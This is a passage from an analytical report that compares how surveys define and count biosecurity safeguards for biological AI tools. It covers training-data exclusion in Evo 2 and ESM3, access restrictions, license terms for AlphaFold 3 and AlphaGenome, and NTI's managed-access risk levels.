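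The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Epoch's database includes tools released after July 2025 and research agents, which can refuse requests. Its safeguard types also don't include access restrictions, which would have hidden some of the measures that the Forum considers widespread. But the Forum offers no count to support the word "widely", and Epoch AI found that most tools do not restrict access. I would trust Epoch's total more than its ranking of safeguard types, since 17 tools are too few to support a ranking when the categories are this uncertain.

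NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* divides safeguards into two groups. Built-in guardrails are technical measures in a tool's development or use, and managed access covers the options between fully open and fully closed release.

The *Code of Ethics* of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, for example by requiring users to follow a code of conduct to get access. To prevent misuse, it also recommends licenses that state a model's intended use. An academic could follow this advice and still get "None described" in Epoch's survey, because the codebook has no type for codes of conduct or licenses.

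The conference's checklist for authors includes a question about safeguards, and the answers can mislead a coder. *HELICS*, a paper about generating synthetic genomes, answers "Yes" and explains that the authors release neither restricted data about individuals nor the trained model, and that they checked whether the model had memorized its training data. These measures mostly protect people's privacy. Under Epoch's rules, a coder would probably not count them, since the explanation doesn't mention biological misuse.

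The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* has a much broader category called "biosecurity actions". Acknowledging dual-use risk in a statement is enough to qualify, as is consulting the community, making recommendations for future work or publishing the results of an evaluation. This breadth suits the repository's purpose of giving developers examples for writing their own statements, but a survey that used the category would report a far higher percentage of tools with safeguards than one that used Epoch's rules.

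The repository and Epoch might both give AlphaFold 3 a "Yes", but for different reasons. The repository credits AlphaFold 3's developers with acknowledging dual-use risk, involving experts in a risk assessment, running evaluations and holding community consultations. None of these would count as a safeguard in Epoch's 2026 results. In a separate field, the repository records that AlphaFold 3 runs on a secure server and that users must log in. Epoch's published definition could well include those restrictions.

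The Global Risk Index doesn't appear to record safeguards. In the method Zakaria describes, the composite score combines only capabilities, maturity and availability. A safeguard could still affect the score indirectly, since keeping the weights private makes a tool less available, and leaving dangerous data out of training may make it less capable. A reader who sees only the final grade can't tell whether a low score reflects a deliberate precaution or a weak tool.

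RAND plans to assess capabilities, accessibility and misuse potential again in the Index's successor. Voluntary safeguards appear in a separate part of that project, a calculator where developers can enter details of their tool and find suggestions for reducing its risk.

### Eight sentences under five definitions

This table shows how the definitions differ, using invented sentences from eight hypothetical papers. Each paper introduces one tool and contains just one sentence that might concern safeguards. The answers follow the most natural reading of each definition.

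| Sentence in the paper | Epoch AI, 2026 codebook | Epoch AI, 2026 results | Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | *Biosecurity Statements Repository* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We removed low-quality viral sequences." | No | No | No | No | No |
| "To prevent misuse, we left out viruses that infect humans." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Weights are available on request." | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
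| "To prevent misuse, we share the weights only with verified researchers." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The tool could be misused, but its benefits are greater." | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Before release, outside experts tested whether the tool could design toxins." | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Our license forbids harmful uses." | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| "Our website blocks sequences that match dangerous pathogens." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

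The sentence about removing low-quality viral sequences does not describe a safeguard under any of the definitions, because the purpose of the removal is to improve the data. A hurried coder, or a program that searches for "removed" near "viral", might easily code it as a safeguard by mistake.

"Weights are available on request" is hard to code because it doesn't include the reason for the restriction or the procedure for granting access. One developer might check each applicant's employer and research plans, while another sends the file to anyone who writes. The codebook has no type for either, so a coder working from Epoch's published description would have to guess. In the 2026 database, 3.8% of the tools are available only through a programming interface, more than the 3.2% that have a safeguard. If coders counted every such limit as a safeguard, whatever its purpose, the headline figure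 could rise considerably.

The sentence about verified researchers states a reason and describes a real obstacle, so it should be easy to classify. It gets a "No" only because the codebook's list of types is incomplete. The model could instead have assigned it the wrong type, but then a researcher would at least have seen it during the manual check.

Whether a license counts as a safeguard is "Unclear" under both of Epoch's published descriptions because the examples of safeguards they give may not be complete. The Frontier Model Forum limits technical safeguards to technical interventions, so a license doesn't qualify as one because it is a legal condition. NeurIPS would be the most likely to count a license as a safeguard.

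Every definition except the repository's counts the website filter as a safeguard. The repository has no biosecurity action for filters and would at most record the filter in its field for secure servers. It does, however, count the sentence that only weighs benefits against risks.

Under four of the five definitions, three of the eight tools get a clear "Yes", and under the 2025 definition, four do. These totals are similar, but the tools counted differ between definitions. Only one tool, the one trained without viruses that infect humans, has a safeguard under all five. The codebook and Epoch's published results both count three tools, but one includes the tool that outside experts tested and the other includes the tool reserved for verified researchers. Two survey teams with similar percentages could check whether they agree by coding the same 50 papers and comparing their answers paper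 by paper.

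## Leaving dangerous data out of training

A sequence model learns from examples, so leaving the genomes of dangerous viruses out of its training data should make it perform badly on those viruses. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call training-data exclusion the "de facto mitigation of choice" for models of DNA and proteins, but only about six biology-specific tools in Epoch AI's 2026 database are known to use it.

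### How exclusion works

The developer first chooses which category of data to leave out. It might cover a group of organisms, such as all viruses that infect mammals, or the entries on an official list of dangerous pathogens. A broader category is more likely to include the data that turns out to be dangerous, but leaving it out also makes the tool less useful to legitimate users.

The developer then filters the corpus, the whole collection of training data. Public databases label most sequences with the organism they came from, so a program can remove every sequence with a certain label. The filter can miss sequences whose labels are missing or wrong. A seawater sample, for example, contains DNA from many organisms, and nobody may have identified all of them.

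After training, the developer tests whether the model does poorly on the removed categories and normally on everything else. The test is necessary because a model may infer something about the missing sequences from related ones in its training data. Black and colleagues note that some researchers expect highly capable biological models to do this.

Developers of genomic models often test with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next letter of a sequence. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct letter. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly gives each a probability of one quarter and has a perplexity of 4. A model that always gives the correct letter a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. If exclusion works, perplexity should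 be close to 4 on the removed sequences and lower on similar sequences kept in training.

Another test uses laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. The model scores the same mutations, and the tester checks how well its ranking matches the laboratory ranking. A correlation of 0 means no agreement, and 1 means identical rankings.

### What Evo 2's developers removed

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a training set of about 8.8 trillion DNA letters. It includes DNA from bacteria, animals, plants and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). They planned to share the model openly and did not want to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

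The exclusion is much broader than that purpose requires, since it also covers viruses of tomatoes and honeybees. Later accounts often describe it more narrowly. Chan and colleagues write that the developers excluded viruses known to infect humans, and a commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, refers to viruses that can infect human cells. A coder who relied on either account would record the wrong category. The error would matter little for biosecurity here, because the human viruses are missing either way, but it could mislead a plant scientist choosing a model.

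Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 had high perplexity on viruses that infect eukaryotes. Its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, although it was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins. When the team tried to get the model to produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

Black and colleagues later measured a median perplexity of about 3.8 on viruses that infect humans, which is close to random guessing. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and shortened the stretch of DNA it reads at once, which may have worsened the score slightly. Their result is only partly independent confirmation, because two team members, Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, also worked on the Evo 2 paper.

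These results fit the claim that exclusion caused the weakness, but they don't show how large the effect was, because some viral genomes may be inherently hard to predict. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the viruses, and compare them. At Evo 2's size, this would be very expensive and would create the model that the developers wanted to avoid.

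### What ESM3's developers removed

ESM3 is a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion weights. The open version is a small one. Users can prompt ESM3 with part of a protein's sequence or structure, or with keywords for what the protein should do, so its developers had to consider hazardous keywords as well as hazardous sequences.

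EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* lists three measures for the open version. The company removed virus-related data and some proteins belonging to organisms on the Select Agents and Toxins List, which covers pathogens and toxins regulated by the US government. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that handles descriptions of function.

The research paper describes the removal a little differently from the model card. Black and colleagues quote it as reporting the removal of "sequences unique to viruses", along with viral and non-viral sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List. "Unique to viruses" suggests that a protein found in both viruses and ordinary cells could have stayed in the training data. But the model card mentions only "some proteins" from the listed organisms, while the paper doesn't limit the removal to "some". Either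 description would count as a "yes" in a survey, but they leave some doubt about which proteins the model was trained on.

The keyword filter is also hard to classify, because a survey coder could count it as part of data exclusion or as a separate technique for preventing hazardous output. Some of the post-training safety techniques that Epoch AI reports for biology-specific models might be measures of this kind.

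*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding viral proteins from training "noticeably reduced" ESM3's performance on virus-related benchmarks. It doesn't give the size of the drop, so readers can't tell from its summary whether ESM3 lost more or less of its ability than Evo 2 did.

### Ordinary cleaning and the problem of motive

Developers discard a lot of data for reasons unrelated to safety. Brixi and colleagues began with 16,704 eukaryotic genomes containing about 10.7 trillion letters. They kept one genome from each group of near-identical ones and dropped fragments that were short or had too many unreadable letters. This left 15,032 genomes and 6.98 trillion letters, so ordinary cleaning removed about a third of the eukaryotic DNA. This cleaning doesn't count as a safeguard in Epoch's survey, but leaving out the viruses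 does, because the developers did it for safety.

Usually the only evidence of why a developer left out data is a sentence in the paper, and the developer may have had more than one reason. A team might leave out viruses both because they are dangerous and because they mutate so fast that they make training harder. If the paper mentions only the training difficulty, the coder has to enter "None described".

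Some tools were trained without pathogen genomes because their subject didn't require them. DNABERT was trained on human DNA, so its developers had no viral genomes to remove. A survey of precautions is right not to give them credit for this. But a reader who wants to know which models have learned from dangerous viruses would group DNABERT with Evo 2, because neither was trained on them.

Shared datasets create a similar problem. Evo 2's training dataset, OpenGenome2, is public and incorporates an earlier dataset from which the developers had already excluded the same viruses. Another group could train a model on OpenGenome2 and exclude those viruses without choosing to. A coder would probably record no safeguard if the group's paper only named the dataset, but might well record one if the paper added that the dataset leaves out certain viruses for safety, even though the model would be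 the same.

Readers may assume that "None described" means the training data contain the hazardous category. A survey could avoid this by using two columns, one for whether the data contain that category and one for the developer's reason. The first column would often have to read "unknown", but that is more accurate than implying that the data are there.

### How strong the protection is

The most systematic test so far is BioRiskEval, which Wei, Che and colleagues introduced in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025). It examines whether leaving dangerous data out of training reduces hazardous capabilities in models whose weights are public, assuming an adversary who has the weights and can change the model.

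BioRiskEval has three parts:

| What it tests | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model predicts viral sequences | About 10.2 million sequences from viruses found in humans | Perplexity |
| How well it predicts the effects of mutations | About 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of laboratory measurements | Agreement between rankings |
| How well it predicts the severity of infection | 369 records for influenza A in mice | Correlation with measured severity |

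The released model's average correlation on the mutation test was just 0.034, which agrees with what Evo 2's developers had found. But Wei and colleagues and Black and colleagues both found that an excluded capability can be partly regained once the weights are public. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on exclusion alone, though they stress that they do not consider it completely ineffective.

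Both teams tested only Evo 2, which Wei and colleagues describe as one of the few open-weight models whose developers explicitly filtered data for safety. The severity test covered only one kind of virus. Neither team tested whether the model could design viral proteins, which may matter more for misuse than predicting the properties of existing ones. Wei and colleagues report that even the strongest correlations were modest and that the model's capabilities are not "readily exploitable for malicious purposes". The studies therefore show that leaving data out is an incomplete safeguard, but not that anyone could turn Evo 2 into a useful tool for making weapons.

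The result also may not apply to every kind of model. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which data filtering remained fairly effective in language models, even against some deliberate attempts to undo it.

Black and colleagues argue that exclusion is still worthwhile because it "raises the bar for misuse". Someone who runs the downloaded model unmodified gets poor results on the excluded viruses. Getting better results takes more data, computing power and expertise, as well as enough knowledge of biology to tell whether the results have improved. This is a good argument when the worry is a person with little training, but it is weaker for a well-equipped laboratory, which may already have all of these.

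Neither study asked people with different levels of skill to try to get around the data exclusion, so we don't know how difficult that is. The difficulty also depends on how easily someone can get the missing data, and much of the sequence data on human viruses is public.

Excluding data also hinders legitimate users. Black and colleagues point out that a model with little knowledge of viruses is less useful for vaccine design, where speed matters most during an outbreak. They add that gene therapy could also benefit from models that can generate working viral genomes. If a developer excludes a broad category and determined users can partly get around it, much of the burden may fall on honest researchers. Developers therefore have reason to choose the category carefully and to test what the exclusion achieved.

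### Securing pathogen data at the source

At present, each developer decides alone which data are too dangerous to use. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed making many of these decisions earlier, by controlling access to the most concerning data before developers can get them. Their plan has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Levels 2 and 3 cover data that connect viruses to particular traits, such as which animals they infect or how easily they spread among people. Level 4 covers data on variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus.

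The controls become stricter at each level and include logs of who has used the data and automatic detection of unusual downloads. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved scientists run their code on the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there.

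The genomes left out of Evo 2's training data belong to Level 1, the lowest level with any restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues are more worried about data that connect a virus's genes to its behavior, because they think the behavior is hard to predict from genes alone. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough about a virus's behavior from sequences, the levels would need revision.

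The plan applies to newly created data, so it would not withdraw viral sequences already public. It also exempts pathogens causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing then helps public health. It could therefore slow the growth of hazardous capabilities, but it would do much less about those that models can learn from existing databases. Its main advantage is consistency, because a small university group would no longer need its own biosecurity expert to decide what to leave out.

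If such a system kept the most dangerous data from ordinary developers, they would have nothing to remove and no reason to mention removing data in their papers. Survey coders would enter "None described", and the share of tools with a recorded safeguard could fall even as the tools became safer.

### What a "yes" for data exclusion means

A "yes" means that a developer reports having removed something hazardous for safety reasons. A developer who removed a few dozen toxin sequences, ran no tests and published the weights would get the same "yes" as one who removed every known virus, showed that the model does no better than chance on them and kept the weights private.

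The most useful addition to a survey entry would be the category of data removed, in the developer's own words. A reader who sees "viruses that infect eukaryotes" can ask whether bacteria and toxins were also removed, whereas "dangerous sequences" is too vague to identify what was left out. If the developer used an official list, the entry should include the list's date, because such lists change.

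A low test score on the removed category means little without a score on comparable data that the developer kept, since the model may do poorly on both. Using more than one kind of test also helps. Wei and colleagues found that perplexity may be a poor guide to what a model has learned about the severity of infection, and Black and colleagues question whether perplexity alone is a suitable measure of risk.

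The entry also needs to record whether the weights are public. If they are private, the developer controls any later change to the model, and the test results should remain valid until the developer makes one. If they are public, the results describe the model as released, and the exclusion is better understood as extra work for someone who wants to misuse it.

A complete entry for Evo 2 could be as short as "excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes; performs near chance on human viruses; weights public". The entry for ESM3 would list the excluded data (viral sequences and sequences from the Select Agents and Toxins List), the lower scores on virus benchmarks, and the availability of the weights to users who accept the company's conditions.

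Coders should be similarly careful about recording "no". Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, the 2026 model card for a later protein model by many of ESM3's developers, describes risk evaluations before release and screening on Biohub's own platform. It names the databases used for training but doesn't state whether the team left anything out, so a coder should record "not stated" rather than "no". Few biology-specific tools in the 2026 database are known to use exclusion, so one person could probably add all of these details in a day.

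## Access restrictions and license terms

An access restriction limits who can run a tool or obtain its weights, without changing what the tool can do. License terms are weaker because they only set rules for people who already have access. Developers often combine the two by making users accept a license before downloading. A survey coder must then decide whether either counts as a safeguard.

### From no release to open download

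Under the most restrictive forms of access, outsiders get only results. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI, describes a US national laboratory with a detailed model of how epidemics would unfold in the United States. Federal agencies propose scenarios, laboratory staff run the model, and the agencies receive briefings.

Other developers share a tool with selected researchers. A second national laboratory in the paper plans to give its design systems to collaborators after checking that they are legitimate. Some of its systems also run laboratory experiments, and outsiders can use those only on site and under supervision.

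A developer can also offer the weights on request. Anyone may apply, and the developer decides who receives them. Google DeepMind does this with AlphaFold 3. Once an applicant has the weights, the developer no longer sees how they are used.

When a tool is offered through a website or programming interface, as with the public AlphaFold Server, the files stay on the developer's computers. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that at launch the server accepted only a fixed list of small molecules and 10 requests a day, later raised to 20. A quota that low rules out large projects, whether beneficial or harmful.

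At the open end, anyone can download the weights, sometimes after clicking to accept a license.

Access restrictions differ in who can use a tool and in what those users receive, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. Everyone may be able to use a public website but get only predictions, while a request form limits access to fewer people but gives them the whole model. A tool can also have several access routes. For AlphaFold 3, anyone can download the code, non-commercial users can run predictions on the server, and approved applicants can get the weights. If a survey has room for only one route, it should record the one that gives users the most, since a person planning harm would try that one first.

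Keeping weights private can also protect less than it seems to. Carter and Butchello point out that if the code and training data are public, a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Retraining is difficult when it costs millions of dollars, but many biological tools are small enough that a university group could retrain one in days or weeks.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

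Under NTI's managed access approach, only users who pass a check can obtain tools that add to biosecurity risk. Carter and Butchello developed the framework from six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop in September 2025. It therefore rests on expert judgment rather than measurements of how often such checks stop people who would misuse the tools.

The framework begins with four risk levels. Level 1 includes, for example, a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. Level 2 includes a general model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory. Level 3 includes a tool that redesigns one harmless virus used in gene therapy to get past existing immunity. Level 4 is for models trained on high-risk pathogens and checked against new experimental data. A tool moves up if it was trained on new laboratory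 data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

The level then determines who should have access, with looser rules for tools that stay on the host's computers:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | The same, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
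| 4 (high) | The same, if a specific project requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Before sharing the weights of a level 2 tool with a researcher, a developer would probably need only an institutional email address and a quick look at the institution's website. For a level 3 tool, the developer might also hold a video call or check a passport, and look for publications or some other link to the scientific community. For level 4, the researcher would also need to document the project, perhaps with a grant letter, and the developer might call a colleague who knows about it. Companies that make DNA to order often require more for hazardous sequences, including signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer.

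The looser rules for interfaces depend on what Carter and Butchello call "appropriate oversight". The host might watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests, or screen what users enter. An interface that nobody monitors still keeps the weights private, but it doesn't meet this condition. Epoch's database has a tag for access through an interface but none for oversight, so a coder can't tell monitored interfaces from unmonitored ones.

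Checks of this kind tend to favor people at well-known institutions. Several experts interviewed for the framework wanted flexible criteria for researchers at newer or poorer organizations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than an automated system to make the decision. Another worried that some scientists would not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

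*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for identity checks on users of biological tools, relies on institutions even more heavily. It argues that universities and companies already vet researchers through hiring, training and biosafety review, so the host of a model can use their judgment instead of guessing users' intentions from their requests. Most designs also need laboratory work to have any practical effect, and that usually requires an institution. The argument is persuasive for outsiders with no laboratory, but weaker for an employee with harmful plans who has already passed the institution's vetting. For such employees, the proposal relies on consequences after misuse.

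Managed access for biology-specific tools is still partly at the planning stage. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to base access to its pandemic preparedness platform on the misuse risk of each dataset or tool. Progress is slow partly because of cost. Small organizations told Carter and Butchello about hosting and legal fees, and someone has to keep checking applicants for years after the project's grant ends.

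Most scientific journals require authors to share data and tools openly, which is another obstacle to restricting access. The group behind the epidemic model said its closed approach left it very few places to publish. Surveys that rely on papers are therefore likely to miss some of the most tightly restricted tools.

NTI recommends targeting managed access at the most powerful models and placing no access restrictions on level 1 tools. When a survey records "no access restriction" for a level 1 tool, the developer is doing what NTI advises, so the tool is not necessarily missing a safeguard.

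### What a license does

A license is permission to use something on certain conditions. If a user breaks the conditions, the permission can end and the developer has grounds for legal action, but the user can still run the files.

AlphaGenome predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), anyone who uses the model's weights accepts the terms. If Google reasonably believes that a user has broken them, it can withdraw the right to use the model, and the user must then delete every copy. Google can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without first proving that it lost money. A user who breaks the terms may also have to cover Google's costs if a third party sues.

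All of these remedies require Google to learn of the breach and find the person responsible. Because a breach may take time to become apparent, the terms extend the period for legal claims. They also send most disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California, which is a serious matter for a university in Boston but probably wouldn't much concern a criminal group using false names.

Licenses for biological tools contain several kinds of condition, and they do different things for biosecurity.

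Non-commercial terms protect a developer's income by limiting use to purposes such as academic research. They would bar a company from using the tool to find a new antibiotic, but might not bar someone from using it to make a toxin for no payment.

Some license terms prohibit misuse directly. AlphaGenome's terms forbid using the model to "perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal or malicious activities", such as by giving instructions for making illegal substances. This clause is unlikely to add much deterrence for someone prepared to develop a biological weapon, which is already a serious crime in many countries. It is more useful in cases short of a crime, where it lets the developer cut off a reckless user without a prosecution.

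A signed agreement tied to an identity check is stronger than terms accepted with a click, because the developer knows whom to pursue. For tools at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello recommend a license that forbids passing the tool on, and suggest requiring a signature instead of a click. For level 1, they consider an ordinary open-source license suitable. One example is the MIT license, which lets people use, change and share software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Developers must write most of these agreements themselves because no standard templates exist for biological AI tools.

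### The terms of AlphaFold 3

To request AlphaFold 3's weights, a researcher fills in a Google DeepMind form with their full name, organizational email address, Google account and country of residence, plus the name, country and website of a non-commercial organization. Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three business days. According to Boston University's guidance for its own researchers, applicants are also asked whether they will share the weights with colleagues at the same organization.

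None of these questions is about what the applicant wants to do with the model. The form is therefore close to NTI's level 2 check, where users must be identifiable and belong to a suitable institution but don't need to give a reason.

Google summarizes the main terms in four points. The weights and predictions are for non-commercial use by or for non-commercial organizations. Users may not use them in commercial work, or use the predictions to train a similar structure predictor. They may not share the weights outside their organization. They may publish predictions if they pass on the terms that apply to them.

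The four points do not mention weapons, toxins or pathogens. Google has a separate prohibited use policy for the weights. The University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* guide for users of its computers lists this policy beside the main terms. A coder who read only the summary would probably record the license's restrictions as purely commercial.

As a technical protection, each copy of the weights contains an identifier specific to the request form. Google may keep records of who downloaded what so that it can investigate violations. If a copy appeared on a public website, Google could probably trace it to the person who requested it. This gives approved users a good reason not to leak the file, though it doesn't prevent copying.

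AlphaFold 3 also shows how easily a license entry can go out of date. According to the request form, the source code has a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page lists the license for the same code as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The code page is more likely to be current, because reports from the code's release in 2024 describe it as non-commercial, as the form still does. Two careful survey coders could therefore check different official pages on the same day and record opposite answers. Both pages give separate terms for the weights, which matter more for misuse.

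### The terms of ESM3

ESM3's open version has lighter access restrictions. Users agree to a license and share some information about themselves before downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The original license, EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, treats downloading as agreement, so users don't have to sign anything.

According to EvolutionaryScale's summary, that license barred users from using the model commercially, offering it to others through a programming interface, or using it for drug development. These terms are far from a biosecurity measure, because the ban on drug development rules out one of the most beneficial uses of a protein model.

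The license on Biohub's *esm3-sm-open-v1* page has since changed to a Cambrian Non-Commercial License, which covers users at non-commercial organizations. The earlier license summary also allowed individuals, so a retired biochemist working alone might have qualified under the old license but not the new one.

People who use models on EvolutionaryScale's computers accept a different license, the *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement*, which forbids reselling access, using the models on behalf of someone else, and training competing models on the results. These terms are again commercial protections, but the agreement also binds users to EvolutionaryScale's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which bans dangerous or harmful uses of the company's services and requires users to disclose work with sequences of concern. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) similarly bans weapons work,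 and allows Biohub to monitor use and end a user's access.

It is less clear whether the ban on harmful use covers someone who runs the downloaded model at home. EvolutionaryScale's policy covers its "applications, products or services", and a lawyer could argue that a downloadable model is a product. Even if the ban applies, the company can't see that person's requests, as it could if the model ran on the company's own computers.

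To record ESM3's terms correctly, a coder would have to read several documents, decide which version of the tool each one covers, and note the date. The paper that introduced ESM3 would help little. Epoch extracts its data from papers, so adding license terms to its survey would require a new kind of search as well as a new column.

### Closed for revenue or closed for safety

AlphaFold 3 is a good test of whether motive should matter, because its developers published their view of the risk. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers consulted more than 50 experts during AlphaFold's development. They concluded that the tool was safe to release and did not materially raise risk compared with other structure predictors already available.

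Google DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's code and weights private and offered only the server. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a reprinted *Nature* news story, the company wanted to balance research access against its commercial interests. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. After scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the results, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so in November 2024.

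NTI's example of a level 1 tool, a predictor of how proteins interact with other molecules, is close to a description of AlphaFold 3. If AlphaFold 3 belongs at level 1, NTI would advise no restriction, and Google's request form is stricter than biosecurity alone requires.

A coder who counts only measures meant to reduce misuse should therefore record no safeguard for AlphaFold 3's restricted access. This seems odd, because the access form makes it harder for an anonymous person to obtain the weights. Carter and Butchello similarly observe that commercial websites offering biological tools were not built to reduce biosecurity risk, but that their controls may serve some of the same purposes.

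Motives for restricting access are also hard to establish. Carter and Butchello found that companies often weigh possible misuse when they decide on access, and that biosecurity is often one consideration among many. A company may have discussed both revenue and safety but mentioned only one in public. A small foundation in their case studies restricts access to its datasets mainly for another reason, to let the scientists who contributed them publish first.

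An access restriction limits who can use a tool whatever the developer's motive, which is a reason to ignore motive when deciding what counts as a safeguard. But motive affects who gets access. AlphaFold 3's form excludes a drug company with an excellent safety record and admits a university researcher who gives no purpose. A developer worried about misuse would more likely ask both applicants about their projects and admit them if the answers were good.

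The reason for restricting access also affects how long the restriction lasts. Google DeepMind relaxed its restrictions after complaints about reproducibility, which was harmless for a tool it considered safe. But a company that restricted a riskier tool only to protect revenue might open access when that revenue disappeared, without anyone considering misuse.

Commercial restrictions also give competitors a reason to build an open substitute. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that a large consortium reconstructed AlphaFold 3 and released the result in October 2025 for anyone to use, including companies. Google's terms still apply to Google's files, but a drug company no longer needs those files to make this kind of prediction.

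As with excluded data, a survey can avoid most of these difficulties by recording the measure and the stated reason separately. For AlphaFold 3, a reader would learn much more from "Weights on request, organizational affiliation required; stated reason commercial" than from a "yes" or a "no".

### The interface-only tools in Epoch's database

Epoch AI's published percentages show that it did not count every closed tool in its survey as having a safeguard. Of the 1,196 tools, 3.8% (about 45) are available only through a programming interface, and 3.2% (about 38) have any documented safeguard. Even if all 38 were interface-only, about seven interface-only tools would have none.

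The minimum is slightly higher because two of the tools with a documented safeguard, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, have public weights and so aren't interface-only. At most 36 interface-only tools can therefore have a documented safeguard, which leaves at least nine without one. The actual number without one is probably larger, since it would be a coincidence if every other tool with a documented safeguard were interface-only.

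This doesn't mean that nine developers neglected safety. Some may have chosen an interface to prevent misuse, which the codebook had no type for.

The figure of 45 is uncertain because Epoch's coders tagged a form of access only if the paper mentioned it, so a tool recorded as interface-only might also have public weights. Epoch also used a separate tag for web pages, and the published results don't make clear how it counted tools with both a web page and a programming interface.

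If the percentages are right, counting every interface-only tool as having a safeguard would raise the total from 38 (3.2%) to between 47 (3.9%) and 83 (6.9%). The total would reach 83 only if none of the interface-only tools is already counted, which is unlikely if many of them are frontier LLMs. Counting only interfaces with a stated safety purpose would add fewer tools, possibly none. Safeguards would still be rare even at 6.9%.

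### Whether a license should count

Licenses could change the result far more. Epoch's codebook has no license type, and there is a reasonable argument for adding one.

Institutions take legal terms seriously. A university that breaks a license risks a lawsuit and the loss of a tool its scientists depend on, and its staff risk their careers. Boston University tells its researchers to make sure they understand AlphaFold 3's terms before submitting the form, and the University of Hong Kong's guide lists the documents they should review. These examples are modest evidence, because they show that universities pass the terms on, not that anyone behaves differently as a result. Still, much of the risk a license can address comes from careless sharing within ordinary institutions, such as a student posting restricted weights on a public site to help a friend, and a clear rule may well prevent some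 of it.

A license also supports other measures. The *Know Your Scientist* proposal depends on consequences for misuse, which a developer can impose more easily if the user has accepted written terms. Carter and Butchello suggest clauses that require users to keep built-in protections when they modify a tool. Such a clause gives the developer grounds to act against a company that removes a protection and sells the result, although it can't physically prevent the removal.

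One argument against counting license terms as safeguards is that breaching a contract will not deter someone who is willing to commit mass murder. If users accept the terms with a click, the developer may not even know who they are. A survey that counted license terms would also give a sentence in a license the same credit as months of work on training data or a system for checking applicants.

The main problem with counting licenses as safeguards is that nearly every published tool has one, even if it only requires users to keep a copyright notice. In a hypothetical set of 100 tools, 95 might have a license, 12 might have a license that forbids harmful use, and two might require a signed agreement and proof of identity. Depending on how it defines a protective license, a survey could report that 95%, 12% or 2% of the tools have one. The 95% figure would be useless for biosecurity and might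 reassure a careless reader.

Counting only clauses against harmful use would avoid the absurd result, but such clauses take almost no effort to add. If surveys counted them as safeguards, developers could copy a standard paragraph into every license, and the percentage of tools with safeguards would climb within a year with little change in who can use the tools or what they can do with them. An identity check is harder to fake because somebody has to carry it out.

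Epoch's codebook rightly leaves licenses out of the safeguard total, but a survey should still record them. A separate field could show whether the terms are non-commercial, whether they forbid harmful use, whether users may pass the tool on, and when the coder read them. If a developer checks users' identities before accepting a signed license, the survey can count that check as an access restriction.

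## Screening of requests and outputs

Screening takes place while a tool is in use, whereas leaving data out of training and restricting access take effect beforehand. A program checks the user's request, or the output the tool is about to return, and may block it. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, 95% of frontier LLMs with safeguards have such screening, compared with 6% of biology-specific models with safeguards.

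### Four checks on a hosted language model

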